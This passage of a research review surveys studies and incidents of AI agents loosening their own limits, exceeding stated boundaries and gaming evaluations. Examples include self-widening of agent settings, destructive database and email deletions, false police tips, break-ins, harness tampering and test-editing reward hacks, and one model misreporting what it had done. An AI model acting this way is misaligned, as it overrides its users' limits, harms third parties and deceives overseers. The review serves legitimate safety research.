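Later research systems have adopted similar protections. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) presents one that runs every experiment in its own container, with 8 gigabytes of memory and a time limit. By default, the system turns off the network before the experiment starts. It also scans the code beforehand for forbidden operations, including the one The AI Scientist's script used to relaunch itself.

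*Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a system for research with human participants that handles time differently. Its coding agent manages its own timeout, up to a fixed ceiling. If that ceiling were at least four hours, the agent could raise its limit from two hours to four as a normal part of its job. The system also monitors storage and checks each library the agent requests, for instance to catch names that are slight misspellings of well-known libraries.

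Sakana AI listed two of the mishaps under the heading "Bloopers". Lu and colleagues called the attempt to get around the time limit creative, but added that it had "potential implications for AI safety". They were more worried about what such a system might do with other tools. They warned that if it had access to laboratories where robots carry out biology experiments, it could create dangerous viruses or poisons before anyone intervened, even if its operators had never intended this.

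The AI Scientist's developers told Dharna and colleagues in a 2026 statement that the attempts were "easy to spot and patch" at current levels of ability, and that they worried more about what a deliberately devious agent might try. The published edits are easy to spot because they are a few lines in a short script, but noticing them in time is harder. In the run that relaunched itself, the processes had already multiplied by the time someone intervened.

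## How often do agents loosen limits that they are able to change?

There is no count of how often The AI Scientist tried to raise its time limit, but Hossain and Mahmud later gave agents access to their own settings and counted how often the agents loosened a limit. With nothing to stop it, the main model saved a forbidden change on 25 of 72 requests. In 17 of those 25 cases, the user had asked for that change. When users asked only for a result, the model still saved a forbidden change on 8 of 36 requests. In experiments with coding agents, rates have ranged from almost zero to more than a quarter, depending on the tasks and the software around the model.

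### Agents that can edit their own settings

Hossain and Mahmud use the term *self-widening* for when an agent changes its own settings in a way that loosens a limit on it. They studied this in Dispach, the software from the home-directory case. It keeps an agent's whole set-up in one file, including its tools, schedule and message channels. The tool for changing these settings checks that a new value has a valid format, then saves it without asking the user to confirm.

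Hossain and Mahmud divide the settings into three classes. *Capability* settings determine what the agent can do, such as which tools it has. *Scope* settings determine where it may act and who can reach it. *Gate* settings control the protections themselves, such as the list of forbidden commands. Under their rule, an agent may change capability settings but not scope or gate settings.

The rule protected six settings in the version they tested:

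- the folders the agent may write to
- the people who may send it messages
- the network address at which it accepts connections
- the name of the variable that holds its access token
- the commands it may not run
- the block on making changes after it has read untrusted text

The study used 18 requests. In six *indirect* requests, the user asked for a result, and the shortest way to get it was to change a protected setting. In one of these, the user wanted to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi network, which meant opening the agent to connections from other machines. Six *direct* requests named the change. The last six were *controls*, which asked for legitimate changes that the agent should have been able to make, such as adding a schedule.

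Every request included permission for the agent to change its settings. In early trials without that permission, the main model changed nothing, because the tool's description included an instruction never to configure anything on its own initiative. The results therefore apply to agents whose users have told them they may change their own settings.

Hossain and Mahmud gave each request to their main model, gpt-5.6-luna, three times in each of two runs. They also gave the requests once to a small model, llama3.2:3b, and later tried two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, once each. Before calling any model, they confirmed that each protected setting could be changed, so that they would not mistake a technical failure for restraint.

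The study compared six conditions. In one, nothing protected the settings. In three others, the agent's instructions prohibited the changes by naming the settings, describing the effects, or doing both. In the last two, the tool itself refused to save changes to protected settings, a check the paper calls a *containment floor*. The tool descriptions didn't mention the check in one of these two conditions and named the protected settings in the other.

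The table gives the results for gpt-5.6-luna. "Tried" means the model called the tool to make a protected change, and "saved" means the change was in the file at the end.

| Protection | Indirect requests: tried / saved | Direct requests: tried / saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 / 8 of 36 | 17 / 17 of 36 |
| Prohibition naming the settings | 10 / 10 of 36 | 0 / 0 of 36 |
| Prohibition describing the effects | 0 / 0 of 36 | 19 / 19 of 36 |
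| Both prohibitions | 3 / 3 of 18 | 1 / 1 of 18 |
| Check in the tool, not mentioned | 3 / 0 of 36 | 23 / 0 of 36 |
| Check in the tool, settings named | 0 / 0 of 35 | 25 / 0 of 36 |

### What happened without protection

The overall rate of 35% combines two different situations. On direct requests, the agent did what its user told it. Hossain and Mahmud still count this as a failure, because a Dispach agent can also receive messages from strangers and the settings tool cannot identify who made a request. A stranger could, for example, persuade the agent to accept messages from more people. Owners who want a wider limit can edit the file by hand. But if only the owner can reach the agent, many of the 17 direct cases look harmless.

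The indirect requests are more informative because the user never mentioned the limit. Their average combines very different results. The wifi request led the model to open its network address in five of six attempts, so the other five requests produced at most three loosened limits in 30 attempts. The request for a file in the home directory, which Hossain and Mahmud based on the original incident, never led to a saved change in 24 attempts across conditions.

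Other models saved protected changes on other requests. Sonnet did so on four of five indirect requests. In one of these, it added a colleague to the list of people who could message it, which gpt-5.6-luna never did without protection. Haiku saved a protected change on one of five requests, and the small model on two of six. The small model's rate is low partly because it had trouble finding the right setting. On one request, it twice tried to change a setting that does not exist.

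The early trials support Hossain and Mahmud's view that this is compliance, since the main model did not change its settings without permission. However, the experiment gave the agents no reason to want wider limits for their own purposes, so it provides little evidence about how an agent that wanted them would behave.

### Prohibitions in other words

A prohibition that named the six settings stopped every direct request, since these used the same names, but did not reduce the number of forbidden changes on indirect requests. A prohibition that described the effects stopped every indirect request but did not reduce the number of forbidden changes on direct ones. Hossain and Mahmud conclude that the model compares a prohibition with the wording of the request, not with what the change would do. Testing each prohibition only with requests that matched its wording would have made both appear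 fully effective.

The counts for individual settings don't fit this explanation entirely. When the prohibition named the settings, the model stopped opening its network address even on the wifi request, which didn't mention that setting, so it must sometimes have connected a differently worded request to a forbidden change. But a request involving a secrets manager, a program that stores passwords and keys, led to a forbidden change in all six attempts, up from at most three with no prohibition. The list of forbidden settings may also have pointed the model to the one that would do the job, but with only six attempts per request, this is a guess.

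With both prohibitions in place, the model still saved a forbidden change on 4 of 36 requests, compared with 12 of 36 in the same run without any prohibition. Naming the settings did not help the small model, which saved a forbidden change on 8 of 11 requests with the prohibition and 7 of 12 without it.

Agents can also exceed a stated limit without changing any setting. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which agents worked in repeated rounds. When the limit on rounds was only in the prompt, the agents exceeded it, and one loop ran for 67 rounds when the limit was 30.

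### Why attempts matter

With the check in the tool, the two main models together tried to make a protected change in 65 of 167 cases. The tool saved none of these changes because its code was written to refuse them, so the informative result is how often the models tried.

Researchers who count only outcomes cannot tell whether a check blocked every attempt or had nothing to block. Hossain and Mahmud had this problem when they tested another of Dispach's protections on six web pages containing malicious instructions. Three runs produced no harmful changes, but the model never attempted any, so the result gave no evidence that the protection worked.

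How often a model tries to loosen a limit also shows how much safety depends on the check. If the check has a gap, a model that tries in 39% of cases will probably find it eventually, while a model that never tries will be safe anyway.

Hossain and Mahmud identified attempts from the data sent to the tool and outcomes from the settings file, and ignored what the model said about either. In one case, the model turned off the block on changes after reading untrusted text, then told the user that it could not turn the block off.

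The attempt counts also show roughly how much the results vary by chance. When the tool descriptions didn't mention the check, the model had no information about it until the tool blocked a change, so it should have made about as many attempts as it did with no protection. The totals were close, at 26 with the unmentioned check and 25 with no protection. But attempts on indirect requests fell from eight to three, while those on direct requests rose from 17 to 23, so differences of five or six cases can apparently arise by chance. The drop from 17 to zero under the prohibition that named the settings is therefore more convincing than the drop from eight to zero under the one that described the effects.

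Hossain and Mahmud acknowledge that the sample is small. They used only six requests of each kind, and a model tends to respond similarly to repeats of the same request, so they put the effective sample for each kind nearer to six than to 36. They did repeated runs with only one model.

They also found a fault in Dispach. After the agent's first action, the harness placed the user's request after the actions taken in response to it. This confused some models more than others. In 23 of 36 replies, Sonnet said the change had been made before the user asked for it. The fault never affected the agent's first action, but it was present in every run, so some of the counts may change when they repeat the experiment.

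The check also covers only the settings tool. An agent with a command line can rewrite the settings file directly, and the rules allow an agent to turn on a command line. In another test, when the agent refused a request, users insisted that it find another way. In all five valid attempts at one of these requests, the main model took the permitted step toward enabling a command line. In the version tested, such changes took effect only after a restart, so the model could not use the command line in the same session.

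### Coding agents and unstated boundaries

Most agents have no dedicated tool for changing their own settings, but they still have to judge what a task allows them to do on a computer. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents go too far on harmless requests. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of some passwords. The task only requires deleting the junk, so an agent that deletes everything has gone too far and destroyed the passwords.

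The researchers call an action *overeager* if it changes something or reads information marked as sensitive, and the request did not explicitly or implicitly authorize it. They created 500 scenarios from 101 hand-written ones and checked that each could be completed without such an action. They then used a fixed program to check the records of about 7,500 runs for forbidden actions.

To test whether stating the boundary helps, Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a block of text describing what the user consented to. They ran both versions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with three models. Removing the block raised the share of runs with an overeager action from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

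A stated limit worked well in these scenarios, whereas Hossain and Mahmud's prohibitions often failed. One likely reason is that each consent block described the boundary for the specific task, while Hossain and Mahmud's model had to work out whether a request fell under a general rule. Qu and colleagues think agents given the block were matching its text rather than working out the boundary.

The effect was much smaller in the full set of 500 scenarios, where the wording, the files and the traps also varied. With GLM-4.6, the rate was only 2.6 percentage points lower in scenarios that stated the boundary than in those that didn't mention it, a difference that could easily be chance. The 76 paired scenarios were hand-picked, and Qu and colleagues treat the larger effect as an upper bound. Results for those scenarios also varied widely between runs. With MiniMax-M2.7 and no consent block,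 overeager actions occurred in 21.1% of cases in one run and 6.6% in another.

The choice of agent software mattered more:

| Agent software | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

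Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rates to the fact that it asks before continuing. It also completed slightly more tasks than the others, so the extra caution had no obvious effect on completion. However, OpenHands had twice as long to finish each task, and the researchers left out its runs that timed out. The products differ in other ways as well, so asking may not explain the whole gap. The highest figure is also a little uncertain, because 27.7% of the 500 runs listed for it is not a whole number.

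Many overeager actions have nothing to do with limits. The closest to an agent loosening its own limits are those in which it removes a protection from the user's code, such as a check that visitors have logged in. In a repeat of the experiment, scenarios of this kind led to an overeager action in 37% of runs with Claude Code, 35% with Gemini CLI, 26% with Codex CLI and 3% with OpenHands. There were only 30 such scenarios. No agent was caught gaining administrator rights in the 13 scenarios designed to tempt it to, although Qu and colleagues say their program has blind spots in the categories where it found nothing.

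The program could also be too strict. When people reviewed 50 runs, they agreed with 19 of the 25 it had flagged and found none it had missed. All six disagreements were in one category, so the rates for that category are probably too high.

A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behavior in 19.51% of harmless tasks over 10,000 runs. In its example, all four agents exposed live passwords when asked only to move an old database to a new format. But *SNARE* adapts its scenarios to bring out this behavior, so the rate does not measure how often it happens in everyday work.

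Dhuri also found that agents' behavior depended on circumstances, though they rarely tried to cross a boundary. One agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, came across an access token in the project files. Without a rules file, it used the token on the online service in all five runs. With the file, it tried to do so only once in five runs, and the gate blocked it. Dhuri considers five runs too few to prove that the file made the difference.

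### Limits that failed in use

In the best-known incidents outside experiments, agents mostly went past a limit without editing it. Often the limit was only an instruction.

*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database, then apologized* (Nolan, 2025) covers Jason Lemkin's July 2025 report that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent had also ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them (SFist, 2025). Both limits were stated, but nothing in the software prevented the agent from reaching the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion should never have been possible. Tom's Hardware reports that the company began separating development databases from live ones automatically and promised an effective code freeze.

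The agent later said that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but posts reproduced by LatestLY show that restoring it worked.

An agent can also lose a limit stated in its instructions. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, in a message quoted by Simon Willison, "don't action until I tell you to". Her inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its earlier conversation to make room, a process called *compaction*. Yue said the agent lost the instruction during compaction and began deleting email.

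The agent's harness removed the sentence that contained this limit, so the agent did not loosen it. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox, where the agent presumably never had to condense the conversation. But the missing sentence does not explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it several times to stop, since those messages were stated limits too. In a post quoted by Goldman (2026), she said she eventually ran to the computer it was running on. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it attempted to delete emails.

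Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers a wider range of limits. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it sent a police department an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model's instructions stated a limit, but it was incomplete. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. A false tip to the police is arguably destructive, but the model had to make that judgment itself. The department's system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

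In other cases in the report, limits were enforced without relying on the model's cooperation but did not cover every route. Claude models got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in their own web-fetching tool. They also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.

Anthropic describes most of the behavior as persistence, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). When a model could not finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. This resembles Hossain and Mahmud's account of agents taking the shortest route to what the user wants. Anthropic thinks that clearer statements of what each task allowed might have prevented some of the cases, but notes that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. The company considers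 the real-world impact minimal. Even so, it replaced instructions about what to do online with an enforced limit, turning off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

None of these reports gives a rate for this behavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives some figures for a more serious kind of case, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so the limit was only stated, although Anthropic believed it was enforced.

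Anthropic first found three cases of Claude breaking into outside systems among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. It later found a fourth among transcripts the first search had missed. A search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from other kinds of work, found no more cases of similar severity. These rates are far below those in the experiments, but they cover only break-ins to outside systems, while Hossain and Mahmud counted every loosened setting.

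## Does a narrower search space make hazardous behaviour rarer?

A narrower search space often makes hazardous behaviour rarer, but not always. Removing actions from an agent cannot worsen its worst possible outcome, but it can make a particular harm more frequent, because an agent that loses one option may use another instead. In the experiments that come closest to a fair test, agents with less access cheated less often. The evidence from systems that rewrite their own agents is harder to interpret, because those systems differ in many ways besides how much they can change.

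### Worst case and frequency

Here is an invented example. An agent attempts a task 100 times. In 60 attempts it takes the honest route its operator had in mind, in 30 it uses a tool that the operator is about to remove, and in 10 it exploits a loophole in the scoring. Once the tool is gone, those 30 attempts have to go somewhere. Suppose they split in the same proportion as the rest, with six honest attempts for every one that uses the loophole:

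| Route | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Honest route | 60 | about 86 |
| Removed tool | 30 | 0 |
| Loophole | 10 | about 14 |

The loophole's share rises from 10% to about 14%, although the operator has only taken something away.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the tool did. If it was harmless, harm has become more common. If every use of it did damage, the number of harmful attempts has fallen from 40 to about 14. More generally, let p be the share of attempts that used the removed action, d the fraction of those attempts that did harm, and q the fraction that do harm by some other route afterwards. If all other attempts stay the same, the overall share of harmful attempts changes by

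p(q − d).

Narrowing therefore makes harm rarer only when q is smaller than d. If the tool is harmless, d is 0, and any attempt that moves to the loophole makes things worse. The example assumes an even split, but all 30 attempts might become honest, or all 30 might move to the loophole.

In each of these cases, fewer kinds of harm remain possible, which makes them easier to guard against. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes grading that takes place outside the agent's environment. An attack on the grade then has to work through the outputs the agent hands over or the way the grader checks them. But as *BenchShield* (2026) points out, a run may respect every declared boundary and still exploit a weak scoring criterion.

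### A reactor controller that lost some of its coils

Dharna and colleagues recount one case in which narrowing the search space solved the problem completely. Researchers working with the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained a neural network to control a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score.

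When a trained network first kept the plasma stable for two seconds, it did so partly by using coils meant for another purpose. This strained the machine so much that the physicists feared something would eventually break, and they asked the team not to use the strategy again. The team removed those coils from the controller's set of actions and retrained it. The new controller managed the plasma without the strain.

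This was an easy case because the harm came from particular coils, so removing them eliminated it, and the controller could still do its job with the remaining coils. The limit was also enforced, since the retrained controller had no way to send commands to the removed coils. In the formula, d was high and q was apparently zero.

However, the team knew which coils to remove only because the physicists had seen the controller use them. Nobody had thought to rule out this way of stabilizing the plasma, because no human engineer would have used it. If the first attempt had broken the machine, narrowing the search space afterwards would not have prevented the damage.

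Dharna and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers limited the evaluator's input. In ACES, a system for generating programming puzzles, one language model writes the puzzles and another labels the skills that each puzzle requires. The aim is to collect puzzles for every combination of skills. In one trial, the first model began adding comments that described its simple code as needing advanced skills, and the second model copied those skills into its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code, so the comments could no longer affect the labels.

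### When the search moves to another weakness

Other researchers closed one loophole, and their agents then used another. In a 2020 hide-and-seek experiment, which Dharna and colleagues also recount, two teams of agents learned to play in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls. The playground had no edges at first, so the hiders, who had a head start, learned to grab a wall and run away behind it forever, and the seekers could never win.

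The researchers enclosed the playground and penalized agents for leaving it, which ended the running. For a while, the teams invented the kind of strategies the researchers had hoped for. Hiders barricaded themselves in rooms, and seekers used ramps to climb over the walls. But later the seekers learned to ride on boxes to the hiders' shelters, which was possible only because of a quirk in how the simulator let agents move. The hiders learned to push ramps out through the new outer walls so that the seekers couldn't use them.

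This doesn't prove that the enclosure caused the later exploits. The agents also had more time to learn, and as long as the hiders could always win by running, neither team had much reason to discover anything else. The enclosure also added new objects to the world, including the outer wall that hiders pushed ramps through, so it didn't only narrow the search space. The worst-case guarantee holds only when someone removes actions and changes nothing else.

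FunSearch's developers also saw a range of loopholes, even though the model wrote only one function in each program. Besides the programs that altered their own inputs or the stored answer, Alex Novikov described to Dharna and colleagues some programs that returned the wrong type of value and others whose outputs triggered rare cases that the scoring code handled badly.

Novikov remarked from experience that narrower kinds of object seem less prone to such tricks, but the account includes no count of how often the loopholes appeared. "Narrower" here refers to what a candidate can do when it runs, not its length, because a short function can do almost anything a long program can. A list of numbers cannot search the computer's memory, but it could still exploit a badly written scoring function, so moving from code to lists would remove only some of these loopholes.

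Patching loopholes one at a time can go on for a long time. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports on models trained in simulated systems of rules, such as those for drug patents and credit cards, while patches closed the loopholes the models found. In five of these systems, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The best scores mostly came early, but the models kept finding loopholes until the end. Some later solutions reused an earlier trick in a form that complied with the patch's wording, because many patches addressed how the exploit looked rather than how it worked.

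In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) checked 1,968 command-line tasks and found 323 that a model could pass without doing the work. Many of these had several separate weaknesses, so fixing one left the others open. The researchers then automated the repairs. One model tries to cheat, a second changes the grading program to stop it, and an honest attempt at the task is used to check that real solutions still pass. The cycle repeats until the first model finds no new way to cheat or the budget runs out. The method worked better on some tasks than others.

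On KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, repairing the grading program cut a stronger model's success at cheating from 76% to 0%. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which cover varied command-line work, repairs cut the same model's success only from 39% to 17%. The result fits the idea that a narrow task has fewer weaknesses to find. But the KernelBench tasks also share a single grading program, so every repair helped all of them, which could explain much of the difference. The researchers had told the models to cheat, so the figures measure their ability to cheat rather than how often they would normally do it.

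### An audit of agents that rewrite themselves

The hide-and-seek agents could not edit the simulator they exploited, but a *self-improving agent* edits its own harness over many rounds. In each round, it proposes a change, runs the changed version on some tasks and scores it. The search then selects which versions to keep. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examined how often such changes break the rules of an honest search.

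The paper treats all edits made in one round as a single change. A change counts as harness tampering if it makes the agent look better without making it more capable, or if it violates a requirement such as staying within permitted access. In the paper's example, most of the change is harmless, but two lines replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before the program saves it.

Wang and colleagues describe each case by where the fault occurs and what it violates. A fault can occur when the harness runs a version, scores it, selects it, records it or passes information to later rounds. It can violate any of seven requirements:

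- a score measures what it is supposed to measure
- a record matches what happened
- each step follows the procedure that governs it
- actions stay within the permitted access
- protected files keep their proper contents
- each result stays linked to the right version, run and source
- nothing required is missing

The overwritten accuracy is a recording fault because the saved record no longer matches the result. These categories don't depend on the agent's intentions or on whether the change helped it, so an edit that accidentally dropped some of the test questions could also count.

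### How well can a model spot tampering?

Real changes had no reliable labels, so Wang and colleagues created changes with known labels. They took changes recorded in three self-improving systems, AFlow, DGM and HyperAgents, and had GPT 5.6 Sol write pairs of edits for the same place in the code. Both edits in a pair appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one violated a requirement. Because the same model wrote both, an auditor could not identify the violation just by recognizing the model's style.

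In the first test, the auditors had to judge whether particular lines were tampering, with about 1,800 examples. Guessing at random gave 49.6% accuracy. In the second test, which was about the same size, they had to find the tampering among the other edits. The table shows some of the results and the cost of the second test.

| Auditor | Correct judgments on given lines | Planted tampering found | Planted harmless edits flagged | Cost |
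|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

The small Qwen model found most of the planted tampering but also flagged four out of five harmless edits, so the share of tampering found is not enough on its own to judge a model.

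Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the real audit because it was cheap and reasonably accurate. It was much worse at identifying the type of fault it had found. In the second test, it identified the right stage for 40.2% of the planted tampering and the right requirement for 46.0%, counting missed edits as wrong. Among the edits it found, it identified the right stage only a little more than half the time.

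### What the audit found

Wang and colleagues then had Luna examine the published records of five systems. ADAS and AFlow are workflow-search systems. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), coding agents rewrite their own code, and HyperAgents can also rewrite the procedure that improves its agents. The fifth system, ScientistOne, is an automated research system included as a borderline case. Its agents edit their workspaces and shared settings, but it does not rewrite its own harness.

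A *finding* is a piece of suspected tampering. The last column is an estimate, the total number of findings divided by the average.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Average findings per round | Total findings | Rounds (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 | 130 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 | 450 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 | 140 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 | 55 |
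| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 | 115 |

The systems also differed in the kinds of fault found. In HyperAgents, 59% of findings concerned scoring, and half concerned edits that did not follow the required procedure. DGM's findings were more varied, with 30% involving records. In ADAS, 42% concerned how the agents ran. Almost half of AFlow's findings, only about ten cases, concerned results no longer linked to the right source. Luna often named the wrong kind of fault on the planted edits, so these breakdowns are less reliable than the overall rates.

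A finding about scoring also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent changed its final score. AFlow's final scorer is outside the workflow, for example, but a workflow may contain its own scoring steps, and a fault in those steps could count as such a finding.

Tampering can do more damage if later versions inherit it. Wang and colleagues traced the ancestors of the best agent in each run and counted the findings still present. The best agents averaged 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM, compared with 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. Some findings entered in the first ten rounds and remained until the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 rounds. The published records of ADAS lacked enough information to reconstruct its agents' ancestry.

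An early fault in the scoring could distort every later decision about which version to keep, so a single edit may have a much larger effect than its share of rounds. But these figures do not show that the search favored tampering. HyperAgents averaged 0.94 findings per round, so a line of five or six ancestors would contain about five findings even if tampering had no effect on which versions survived. AFlow and ScientistOne also had much shorter runs, of 20 rounds at most, so they had less time to accumulate faults.

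### Why the audit is not a clean test of width

The table only partly supports the idea that a narrower search space makes hazardous behaviour rarer. AFlow, which builds its workflows from approved steps, has the lowest rate, and three systems with more freedom have rates of over 60%. But among those three, the rate does not consistently rise with freedom. ADAS has the highest rate, although its agents write a function inside a fixed framework and DGM's agents can rewrite much more. By average findings per round, DGM ranks first of the three and HyperAgents, which can change the most, ranks last.

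The systems also used different tasks, instructions and code, and a difference in models alone could produce a gap of this size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models the same multi-step tasks in the same environment and recorded how often they took illegitimate shortcuts. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but different later training, had a rate of 0.6%.

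The auditor may also have made more errors on some of the five systems than on others. The more edits a change contains, the more likely the auditor is to raise a false alarm. If Luna flagged each harmless edit 6.3% of the time, independently of the others, a change with three harmless edits would have an 18% chance of at least one false finding, and a change with ten would have a 48% chance. The real effect is probably smaller, because the planted edits were designed to resemble tampering, unlike most ordinary edits. Even so, a system that makes larger changes could have a higher measured rate without tampering more. ADAS writes a whole new agent in every round, so the auditor has a lot to examine.

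Luna's accuracy on ADAS is also unknown, since the planted edits came only from AFlow, DGM and HyperAgents. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's findings on real changes by hand, but the main paper gives no error rate for them. The audit is good evidence that suspicious edits occur in all five systems, but it can't show how much the width of their search spaces contributes to the differences between them.

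### What a fair experiment would look like

Researchers could isolate the effect of the search space's width by giving every run the same model, tasks, instructions, budget and starting code, and varying only what the agent can change. They would randomly assign runs to groups. In one group, the agent might be able to change only the prompts. In another, it might also be able to change the code that connects the steps, and in a third, the whole agent, including the code that records its scores.

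They would also need a measurement that none of the agents could affect. They could rescore every version with a clean copy of the evaluator and compare the protected files with the originals. If they also used an AI auditor, it should not know which group a change came from, and they should report its findings both per edit and per round. Recording every attempt, successful or not, and the route it took would show whether blocked agents gave up or tried something else.

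Such an experiment would need about 900 independent attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 14% in the invented example, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Rounds of a single self-improvement run don't count as independent, because each version inherits code from earlier ones. Even HyperAgents' 450 or so rounds would be far too few.

*Self-Harness* (2026) already has much of the structure needed to test this. A model improves its own harness by editing only certain declared parts, while the model, the evaluator and the test procedure stay fixed. The agents passed more tasks in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The study measured performance but not tampering, and researchers could repeat it with more or fewer editable parts and measure both.

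### Experiments that change one limit at a time

Some studies have varied an agent's freedom while keeping other things the same. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is an early example. It describes experiments that trained agents on flawed scores in four simulated environments, varying how finely the agents could control their actions, as well as model size, training length and the quality of their observations. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed measure but did worse at the real goal. Sometimes their performance on the real goal fell suddenly once they passed a certain level of ability.

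Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, came closer to the experiment described above. They gave agents three machine-learning tasks under four sets of permissions, which covered every combination of two restrictions. Under one restriction, a clean copy of the evaluator outside the workspace computed the reported score, so the agents' edits to the evaluator could not affect it. Under the other, the training code could not read the test data. Each of two models had 240 runs under each set of permissions, and nobody told the agents to cheat.

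Edits to the evaluator compromised the score in half of the runs when those edits counted, and in none when the clean copy computed the score. That drop to zero follows from the design. It is more informative that agents never tried the other route, reading the test data during training, even when they could and their edits to the evaluator no longer worked. In the formula, q was therefore zero for this pair of routes.

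This evidence is encouraging but limited. The models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, were small and old, and may not have been able to find another route. The 50% figure is also strangely round. Half of the runs used one agent design and half used another, so one design may always have edited the evaluator while the other never did.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran scripted attacks that tried both routes every time. Blocking only one route left the other open in every run, and only both limits together stopped the attacks. An agent that kept trying to cheat could presumably have used the open route too.

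Thaman tested four protections on the same tasks, separately and together. The one closest to simple narrowing limited the agent's file access to the inputs for its current step and folders for its answers and temporary work. In one run without this limit, OpenAI's o3 found and copied precomputed answers from a file that the task did not mention. With the limit, o3 solved the task honestly.

| Protection | Runs with an illegitimate shortcut |
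|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Limited file access | 4.1% |
| File names or codes that vary between runs | 5.2% |
| Checks on intermediate steps | 4.4% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, with strict checks | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Each protection on its own cut the rate of shortcuts by at least a fifth, which suggests that most blocked agents did not move to another shortcut. The share of tasks that agents completed barely changed, from 83.2% with no protection to 82.8% with all four. However, Thaman detected shortcuts with fixed rules, so the measured rate would also have fallen if some agents had moved to a shortcut that the rules did not cover. A manual check of 50 runs that the rules had not flagged found no missed cases.

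The effect of a limit also depends on how each model cheats. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave coding agents tests that contradicted the written task, so an agent could pass only by violating the task. They told the agents to follow the written task and not to change the tests, but GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of these tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%.

Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, so making the tests read-only was particularly effective against Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including writing code that recognized a specific test and returned the expected answer, which read-only tests don't prevent. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for all the models, but they also did worse on ordinary tasks.

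The same study found that agents cheated more on realistic software tasks when they had a Python tool and a text editor as well as a command line. The extra tools can't have widened the reachable set much, since a command line already allows the same things. Zhong and colleagues suspect that models cheat more when given tools because most of their later training took place in similar set-ups. If so, removing a tool might reduce cheating even when the agent can still do everything it could before.

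### When narrowing makes honest work harder

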